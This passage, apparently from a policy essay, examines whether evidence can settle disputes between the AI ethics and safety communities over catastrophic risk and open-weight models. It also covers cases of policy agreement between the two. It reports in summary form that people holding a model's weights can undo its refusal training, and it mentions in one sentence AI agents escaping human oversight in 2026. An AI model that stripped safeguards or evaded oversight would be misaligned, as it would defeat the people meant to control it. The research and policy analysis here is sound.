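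Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. By then, AI-written propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can use household devices to attack power stations. None of these problems is fatal on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, financial markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information start to riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

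In the decisive case, one system causes the damage and can reach almost every part of society. In the accumulative case, many systems each damage a few parts, and the damage spreads because those parts depend on each other. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced AI for decisive risk, and for accumulative risk, a network of regulators who watch their own sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators do.

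Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the weaker claim that present AI can worsen other threats to humanity even if it does not cause a collapse by itself. Dori-Hacohen made a similar claim to Reuters after the pause letter.

If either argument is right, some work on present harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe. But Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. A biased loan decision can ruin someone's life without making civilisation any more fragile, and many ethics researchers would want to prevent it anyway.

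Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity survived and recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered. The step from a global crisis to an unrecoverable one is therefore the least supported part of the argument.

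Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring and computer simulations. She may be right about monitoring, but simulations could disagree, as rival energy models do, because their makers assumed different things, such as whether people in a blackout help their neighbours or riot.

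Researchers can test many of the individual links, such as whether fake videos reduce trust in real ones or whether trading programs make a market fall faster. In principle, such studies could show that a link is weak enough to leave out. They cannot show where the point of no return lies, because society would have to pass it first. The whole claim is therefore only partly tractable, but either coalition could learn from evidence on particular links even if the others remain unsettled.

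### How likely is catastrophe?

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses burn down every year and the fires are recorded, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable, so researchers have to rely on subjective judgement or scenarios.

One way to make a judgement more precise is to split it into steps. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critique of recent predictions of doom, identifies three links in the standard argument. AI would start to improve itself at an accelerating rate, it would become superintelligent, and its goals would turn out to be lethal to humanity. The chance of catastrophe by this route is a product:

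*chance of rapid self-improvement* × *chance that it leads to superintelligence* × *chance that the superintelligence is lethal*

Disagreements about each link multiply into a much larger disagreement about the result. In the 2023 forecasting exercise, the median concerned participant ended at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. As an illustration, if each of them considered all three links equally likely, the concerned participant would put each link at about 58% and the sceptic at about 11%, a ratio of only about five and a half.

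Splitting the argument into steps doesn't make the final number objective, however. Multiplying the probabilities of three steps leaves out other possible routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse or the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. People may also underestimate how likely a later step becomes once the earlier ones have happened.

Even waiting until 2100 would settle little. The sceptic puts the chance of no catastrophe by then at 99.88%, and the concerned participant puts it at 80%. If a catastrophe occurred, there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts. If none occurred, someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible should favour the sceptic's by only about 56% to 44%.

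The overall probability of catastrophe therefore fails most of the checklist. There is no agreed measure, nobody can run the experiment, and an answer would come too late to be useful. The probability also depends on how governments and companies respond to the forecasts, and it is close to the centre of the safety coalition's case. At best, evidence can narrow the disagreement about individual links, especially those that researchers can observe within a few years.

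### How much should future people count?

No experiment can show whether a government should count only people alive today or give future people equal weight. Suppose it can spend a sum of money either on preventing 1,000 deaths over the next decade or on reducing the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. About eight billion people are alive, so the second option would save 80 of them on average, and someone who counts only present people should prefer the first. But if 800 billion more people will live if humanity survives, the second option is worth about 8,080 lives to someone who gives them equal weight, and that person should prefer it.

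The answer depends on values, but the facts determine how much. If the same money reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 present people on average, and even someone who ignored future generations would prefer to spend it that way. A safety advocate who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely within decades therefore does not need to appeal to future people. The argument about them matters most when the reduction in risk is tiny.

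Kasirzadeh notes that many prominent writers on existential risk from AI hold views such as longtermism, which gives great moral importance to people in the far future. Some ethics researchers consider such views irrelevant or objectionable. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the objection that wealthy people in the global North concentrate on "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Better information could correct any such ignorance. But the objection also concerns who has the right to choose whose suffering comes first, and even complete evidence about harms would not settle that.

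People sometimes change their values after hearing an argument. A philosopher might persuade someone that a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant, or that people have stronger duties to those they are already harming. A lasting change of this kind could count as one coalition learning from the other, but a forum for technical evidence would be a poor place to look for it.

### How the disputes compare

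The ratings below involve some judgement and depend most on whether the two sides could agree on a measure. A "yes" in the column on strategic reactions means the dispute is harder to settle.

| Dispute | Shared measure? | Secondary belief? | Experiments? | Strategic reactions? | Answer in time? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does talk of catastrophe make the public less worried about present harms? | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little | Yes | Tractable |
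| Does it take money and legislators' time from present harms? | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Perhaps | Partly tractable |
| Can AI do a particular kind of work? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it dates quickly | Tractable |
| Is "artificial intelligence" a coherent category? | No | Not for some critics | No | No | No | Not tractable |
| Does a test measure what its makers say? | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tractable |
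| Do present harms build up into catastrophe? | For some links | Partly | For some links | Yes | For some links | Partly tractable |
| How likely is catastrophe? | No | No | No | Yes | No | Not tractable |
| How much should future people count? | No | No | No | No | No | Not tractable |

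## Which disputes over open and restricted models can evidence settle?

People in both coalitions also disagree about whether developers should let anyone download powerful AI models. Researchers can test more of the claims in this dispute than in the one over catastrophe, because the models already exist and outsiders can study the open ones directly.

### What can be open

A developer can release a model's weights, code or training data. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and change the model. The code shows how the developer built and trained the model, and the training data show what it learned from. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), developers often call a model open when they have released only the weights. A developer can also keep everything private and let people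 use the model through a website, or give selected researchers closer, supervised access.

Weights alone do not make a model transparent. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that researchers need the training data to tell whether a model has amplified a bias in that data. Nor can researchers learn about labour practices or energy use from the weights. An ethics researcher may therefore learn little more from an open-weight model than from a closed one. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) calls for "truly open source" models for similar reasons.

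A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer of a closed model can block a user, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Once people have copied an open model, its developer cannot recall the copies, see how people use them or make anyone install a fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting websites can still remove a model, which deters many casual users but does not affect existing copies. Withholding a safe model by mistake has real drawbacks, but the developer can end them by releasing the model.

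### Who wants what

Some people who worry about concentrated power defend openness as a check on it. Kapoor and Narayanan, who criticised the 2023 pause letter, make this case with their co-authors in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may do, whereas people can adapt an open model to their own standards. Some of the co-authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that release or host open models, so they also had a professional interest in the argument.

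Others with the same worry think openness does little about it. Kapoor and colleagues cite Widder and colleagues for the point that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for computing power and specialised chips. A start-up that downloads a free model may still have to rent computers from a large technology company. On this view, openness may even benefit the largest firms, because every new user of a free model is a potential customer for their computers.

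The safety coalition is divided too. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early case for caution, and for other ways to get the benefits of openness, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Most of them came from institutes that study AI governance or catastrophic risk, but one worked at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Tse and colleagues' framework, by contrast, is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases some of the strongest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues count the spread of power among the benefits of openness, but want developers to set stricter limits before releasing weights than for a closed model.

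Companies do not split into clear camps either. Microsoft (2026) argued in an open letter that open-weight models expand access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over their technology. In July 2026, the safety-minded Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia both opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

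Someone's view of catastrophic risk therefore doesn't reliably predict their view of open models. This should make learning easier if the two coalitions behave like the organisations in the German pension debate, which were more open to proposals from others they had agreed with before. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher who both want access to weights already agree on at least one issue.

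### The marginal-risk framework

A common mistake in this dispute is to show that someone could misuse an open model and conclude that releasing it was dangerous. The same person might have done as much harm with a search engine. Marginal risk is the extra risk a release creates beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it, and applied them to the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent:

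1. **Identify the threat.** Analysts should say who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources. In this example, individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long made such images with ordinary editing software. An automated service on the messaging app Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 images of women by 2020.
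3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Open image models made it much easier for people without technical skills to produce images of a particular person, and victims had already suffered clear harm. Developers of closed models could at least enforce some restrictions.
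5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Many of the models could run on a phone, so nobody could hope to withdraw them. Authorities and platforms could still act against models that people had adapted for this purpose, and against the images.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Later models might have better safeguards, but the earlier ones would remain available, and abusers could move to platforms with less moderation.

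Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models created a considerable marginal risk of this abuse. They applied the same steps to automated searches for software vulnerabilities and judged the marginal risk low. In early 2024, then, the more serious of the two risks was a present harm of the kind that concerns the ethics coalition. A person could oppose releasing an image model on those grounds without believing that AI threatens civilisation.

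A new assessment could hardly rely on the 2024 judgement about software. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence then that malicious users had successfully automated the search for vulnerabilities with open models. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers had used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. This evidence does not complete the six steps, since a closed model might have done the same and defenders can use AI too.

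The framework also helps explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six did not complete every step. One researcher might show that a model gives accurate information about pathogens, while another shows that the same information is on the internet. Both can be right because they completed different steps.

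Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and it covers only threats that someone has already thought of.

### Do small increments add up?

A developer can pass a marginal-risk test by comparing its model with the last one that somebody else released. If every developer does this, a series of small increases could become a large one. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth compared with the model before it. After ten releases, the chance would be

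1.1 × 1.1 × … × 1.1 (ten times) ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start, although no single release had made much difference.

Developers use other open models as their baseline. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same, so the release added little to what people could already download. But the best models on this test were all within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the total change since the first open models was probably much larger than the change from this release.

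Small trials would make the problem worse. Suppose ten people attempt a task with a new open model, ten others attempt it with an older one, and half of the second group succeed. All ten using the new model would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A trial this small would almost certainly miss an increase of a tenth.

Defenders of the framework reasonably reply that withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. Comparing a new model with the latest open one shows what releasing it would change. To measure the combined effect of all releases, researchers need a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines, so a developer could report both comparisons. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison at the time of release does not settle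 what harm may come later.

### How much does AI help a malicious user?

The best evidence on biological misuse comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use the leading closed models of mid-2025, without the companies' usual safety filters. Nobody told the participants how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

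Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because only nine people succeeded, this result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

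AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

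These studies are consistent if AI is better at supplying knowledge than at replacing practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws a similar distinction, but also describes newer models giving accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory procedure. The results count against both the safety advocate's expectation that AI would turn novices into capable virologists by 2025 and the critic's view that chatbots merely repeat what people can find online. They may not hold for the models of late 2026, or for people who already have laboratory training.

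Neither trial measured the marginal risk of openness, because both compared AI with the internet and used mainly closed models. To measure it, researchers would need to give some people an open model and others a closed model with its normal safeguards. Even then, they could test only safer substitutes for an attack, and attackers may find methods that the participants did not.

### How far do open models lag behind closed ones?

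The lag between closed and open models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can break into a particular kind of computer network today, an open model may be able to do so some months later, with no company able to monitor its users.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how models performed on 70 short tasks and in attacks on a set of simulated networks. One of these attacks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through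 most of 2025.

The answer depends heavily on the test. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI also tested:

| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
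| CAISI's benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| AISI's 32-step network attack | None, as it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

People could cite a two-month lag to make open models look impressive or an eight-month lag to make them look harmless. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, which makes its estimate harder to dismiss.

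The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up once the closed model was no longer clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. When the open model's estimated score had to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also warns that both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and the leading companies keep some of their best closed models unreleased.

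The lag may not keep shrinking. AISI's researchers observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability so far in two closed models from April 2026, and cautioned that open models might not match them as quickly. In October, Epoch AI put the lag on hacking at six to seven months. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, was significantly behind the newest closed models.

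These studies measure the time between releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this from how long withholding a model delays a particular user. A criminal with a stolen account on a closed service might not have to wait at all, while a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company might have to wait for an equally good open model. Someone who claims that restrictions buy time therefore needs to say who is delayed and how defenders will use that time.

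### Do safeguards in released models last?

Developers train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests and can measure how well this works at release. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection AI reports that its first open-weight model, Beam, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. But these figures describe the model before anyone has modified it.

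Current safeguards are unreliable once people have a model's weights. AISI reports that someone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that safeguards barely hindered its researchers' tests of recent open models. Tse and colleagues add that safeguards can weaken even when people customise a model for harmless purposes. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on refusals to make a dangerous open model safe. However, it comes from capability tests and reviews of earlier work, not a controlled comparison of how long different safeguards last.

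Closed models have weak safeguards too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which relied mainly on closed models, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm. If that is typical, opening a model removes less protection than its developer might suggest. But only the developer of a closed model can ban a user or repair a safeguard after it fails.

The coalitions could test safeguards together without publishing how to defeat them. An independent team could be given a fixed budget and a few weeks to try to defeat a model's safeguards, and then report only whether it succeeded and how much time and money it needed. One success would show that the safeguards could fail. If the team failed, the result would be less informative, because attackers can keep trying for years on a model that nobody can recall.

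### How much outside research depends on open weights?

Both coalitions need outsiders to check companies' claims. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates or compares models or examines their inner workings. A developer may change a closed model without notice, and researchers usually cannot tell whether its training data included the test questions. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights.

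This is good evidence that some research needs open weights, but it does not show how much, and nobody appears to have counted. Researchers could take a random sample of recent safety and ethics papers and record which ones relied on downloadable weights. They could then ask the authors whether an older or smaller open model, or supervised access to a closed one, would have been enough. The question about supervised access is the most important for policy, because such access might preserve much of the benefit without an irreversible release. But supervised access would also let companies choose their own examiners, which a critic of corporate influence would have good reason to reject.

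Counting the safety studies that relied on open models, and noting which models they used, would take little work, and neither coalition would have to give up much if the results surprised it. Safety researchers who oppose open releases might learn how much of their field depends on them, and advocates of open models might learn that most of the studies used models far behind the frontier.

### Does openness spread power or concentrate it?

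The evidence is clearest on whether open and closed models compete. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that open-weight models and the organisations making them have grown faster in number since 2023 than their closed counterparts. In one online marketplace, the balance between open and closed models shifted with their relative prices and abilities, as one would expect if they competed for the same customers.

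Open models can also be much cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. But the paper concludes that open models currently put pressure mainly on companies' income from their models, and less on their advantages in distribution, private data and customer relationships. A company could therefore lose model sales but keep most of its power. The low prices also help attackers.

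Releasing models openly can shift power between countries as well as between companies. A separate Stanford HAI brief suggests that the worldwide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries depend on which for technology. A government might welcome independence from American companies but come to rely on Chinese ones, although it could keep running any model it had already downloaded.

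Researchers can measure prices and market shares, but they have no agreed measure of "power". One person may mean the ability to choose a supplier, another the ability to decide what a model will refuse to do, and another control of the chips. Open models could spread the first two kinds of power without changing who controls the chips. It would help to ask people which kind they mean, since some of them may already agree about the facts.

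Even complete answers would not settle how to weigh the benefits against the risks. Suppose everyone accepted that releasing a model would help thousands of small organisations and slightly raise the chance of a deadly attack. Someone who fears corporate control more than terrorism could still support the release, and someone with the opposite priority could still reject it.

### Policy in late 2026

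Lawmakers have not adopted a common approach to open weights. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties to document their models and inform the businesses that use them. These providers must still have a policy for respecting copyright. Researchers who study bias may think access to the weights does not make up for the exemption, because they cannot get the missing information about training data from the weights.

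The US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for including them. Release is irreversible, which supports this view, since a review afterwards would come too late. Reviewing closed models still provides some warning, because the lag studies suggest that open models may have similar abilities within months.

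Members of Congress are pursuing different aims. One bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). For open-weight models, that power would be most useful before release.

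Legal limits may matter as much as evidence. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work only at certain points, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether American law treats weights as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Courts will have to decide whether weights are speech, whatever the coalitions learn about misuse.

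### How the disputes compare

These ratings use the same five questions as the ratings of the disputes over catastrophic risk and present harms. A "yes" in the column on strategic reactions again means that a dispute is harder to settle.

| Dispute | Shared measure? | Secondary belief? | Experiments? | Strategic reactions? | Answer in time? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a model help a malicious user beyond existing tools? | For particular tasks | Yes | On safer substitutes | Yes | Yes, but it dates quickly | Partly tractable |
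| How far do open models lag behind closed ones? | Yes, if both sides choose the tests beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it dates quickly | Tractable |
| Do safeguards in released weights last? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for failures, no for lasting success | Tractable |
| How much outside research depends on open weights? | Probably | Yes | Rarely | A little | Yes | Tractable, but little studied |
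| Does openness spread or concentrate power? | For some markets | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Slowly | Partly tractable |
| How much risk are the benefits of openness worth? | No | No | No | No | No | Not tractable |

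## Can the coalitions cooperate without changing their minds?

Legislators have to decide whether to restrict open models, even though no evidence can show how much risk the models' benefits justify. The coalitions may never agree on that question, but they could support the same measure for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, two judges can agree that an employer must compensate a dismissed worker without agreeing on whether the reason is to be fair to the worker or to deter bad employers.

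### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021) proposed such agreements for AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They wrote about people concerned with "near-term" and "long-term" problems, who correspond roughly to the ethics and safety coalitions. They thought such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

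The two coalitions might be able to cooperate in four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on surveillance and manipulation. An ethics researcher might want to limit surveillance because it harms people today. A safety researcher might want the same limits because a future government could use AI surveillance to impose its values permanently. Each can support the limits without accepting the other's reason.

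Stix and Maas assume that a united community has more influence than a divided one, and offer a few historical cases in support. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. By contrast, a public quarrel between two nanotechnology experts in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. But the opponents of missile defence also shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked, so their case is better evidence for the value of shared beliefs than for the value of agreement without them.

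Stix and Maas see three risks in their own proposal. People who have not examined their disagreement may not know which future question will end their agreement. They may settle on one policy too soon, when more discussion would have led both sides to prefer another. They may also agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible development, which hides the dispute without producing a policy. Stix and Maas therefore recommend limiting such agreements to specific measures that someone can carry out.

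### Fracking chemicals in Colorado

Colorado's 2011 rule on fracking chemicals was specific in this way. It required companies to list the chemicals they used, and their concentrations, on a public website. Companies could withhold trade secrets if they named each chemical's family, but had to reveal the secrets to regulators or health professionals who needed them to treat patients or deal with a spill. Industry and environmental groups both called the rule a victory.

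Heikkila and colleagues scored the positions that each side took in its documents before, during and after the rulemaking:

| Average position | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry on fracking (−1 against, 1 in favour) | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Environmental groups on fracking | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Industry on disclosure (0 against or neutral, 1 in favour) | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
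| Environmental groups on disclosure | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The gap on disclosure shrank from 0.41 to 0.02, while the gap on fracking grew from 1.69 to the maximum of 2. The last industry figures come from only nine documents, so the direction of the changes matters more than their exact sizes. The agreement did not make the two sides friendlier. Environmental groups portrayed the industry as a villain in 87% of their documents, about as often after the rule as before it.

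Heikkila and colleagues also interviewed people from 14 organisations. Several said the industry had learned that telling the public not to worry about fracking did not work, and that it would have to support disclosure to win people's trust. The industry could learn this lesson about public relations without accepting that fracking threatened groundwater. None of the interviewees described similar learning by environmental groups.

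Bargaining explains much of the rest. The governor, John Hickenlooper, pressed for a deal, and both sides wanted one before the state legislature met in January 2012 and decided the matter for them. The oilfield company Halliburton and the Environmental Defense Fund, which had already argued about disclosure in Arkansas and Texas, did much of the negotiating in private. Interviewees thought the small number of negotiators made agreement easier, but some of the environmental groups left out were unhappy with the result.

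A Swiss case suggests that rivals can do this on a larger scale. Metz, Lieberherr and colleagues studied a 2014 reform that made farm policy greener (*Policy Change Through Negotiated Agreements*, 2021). The deal depended on groups of organisations from different coalitions that shared secondary beliefs. Green and conservative organisations each gave up some demands and won others. Koebele and Crow (2023) also describe a negotiated agreement in environmental governance between people with different beliefs.

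### The campaign against a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a provision to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Demand Progress, an American campaign group, organised a letter against it. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, reports that it signed the letter along with more than 140 other organisations.

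The full list of signatories, in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), includes members of both coalitions. The ethics signatories were the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, and Data & Society, which studies technology's effects on society. The safety signatories were Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for rules on advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety did not sign. The two coalitions were a small part of the alliance, and most of the other signatories were unions, artists' organisations, and civil rights and consumer groups that belong to neither.

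The signatories gave reasons that each coalition would recognise. They warned of discriminatory algorithms, chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, and sexual deepfakes, but also of AI that helps people attack power grids or make biological weapons. They did not have to say which danger was worst, and they acknowledged that they would disagree about other parts of the bill.

All but one senator voted to remove the provision in July. A vote that lopsided probably had many causes, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. When supporters of a ban tried again in November through a defence bill, more than 250 organisations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*.

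This was an easy case for an incompletely theorized agreement because stopping the ban left existing state laws in place, so the signatories did not have to agree on what a good AI law would contain. The demand became more absolute in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to President Trump that July, in which the signatories wrote that there was "no acceptable version" of a moratorium. The Distributed AI Research Institute and Encode AI signed again, but Americans for Responsible Innovation is not on the list. It may have objected to the wording or missed the deadline.

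### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute now counts 134,015 signatures.

The signatories disagree about politics. They include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. The reasons for the ban also varied. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) lists mass unemployment and the loss of freedom and dignity alongside the loss of human control.

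But an alliance of left and right may not include both safety and ethics. The AI scientists SpaceDaily names, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, are all prominent in AI safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, which compares them only with the signatories of other letters for the same cause.

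The statement may also be harder for ethics researchers to support than the letter on state laws. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a marketing story could accept a ban on it, since the ban would forbid nothing real. But signing would make the story more believable, because a ban implies that superintelligence is a serious possibility. People can support one measure for different reasons only if the measure doesn't imply an answer to the question they disagree on. The letter meets that condition, since a state's right to regulate AI implies nothing about how capable AI will become.

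### The Great American AI Act

The coalitions faced a harder test in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page text dealt mainly with the safety of AI models and AI's effects on work. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

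The draft included federal rules on catastrophic risk, which the safety coalition had long wanted. The Institute for Law & AI called it "a comprehensive frontier AI safety bill". In exchange, it would override some state laws that civil rights groups valued as protection against discrimination. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected that the draft left civil rights behind. She warned that faulty AI systems would shut people out of jobs and housing, or even put them in prison.

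At least one safety group did not take the deal, which suggests that agreement between the coalitions is not only a matter of convenience. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the draft's distinction between developing AI and deploying it does not hold in practice. The developer controls the training data and the safety techniques, so the developer has to fix a model that is biased or dangerous. A ban on state laws on AI development could therefore remove protections that both coalitions care about. The argument is partly technical, and researchers could check that part by comparing how well developers and their customers can correct the same bias.

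The alliance then moved from opposing a bill to asking for one. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the signatories asked the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, require independent evaluations, and continue to let states pass stronger laws. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute signed, as did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause, which campaigns for democratic reform.

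These organisations endorsed the safety coalition's reasons as well as its measures. They wrote that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and did not mention discrimination. Some may have changed their minds after that summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human oversight. Others may have accepted the wording because they wanted the rules.

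Two days earlier, Common Cause and others (2026) had written to Senate leaders about a different bill, which would let financial firms test AI under exemptions from existing law. They feared that the tests would lead to discrimination in housing and lending. All nine signatories were civil rights, housing, consumer or similar advocacy organisations. No AI safety group signed, though the safety groups may not have been invited, and financial law is outside their usual work. Common Cause, however, put its name to the safety coalition's concern that same week.

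Campaigners have also pressured candidates for office. In October, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported on a letter in which the campaign group Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. If groups from both camps carried out that threat together, it would be stronger evidence of a coalition than their signatures.

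### When a bargain will do

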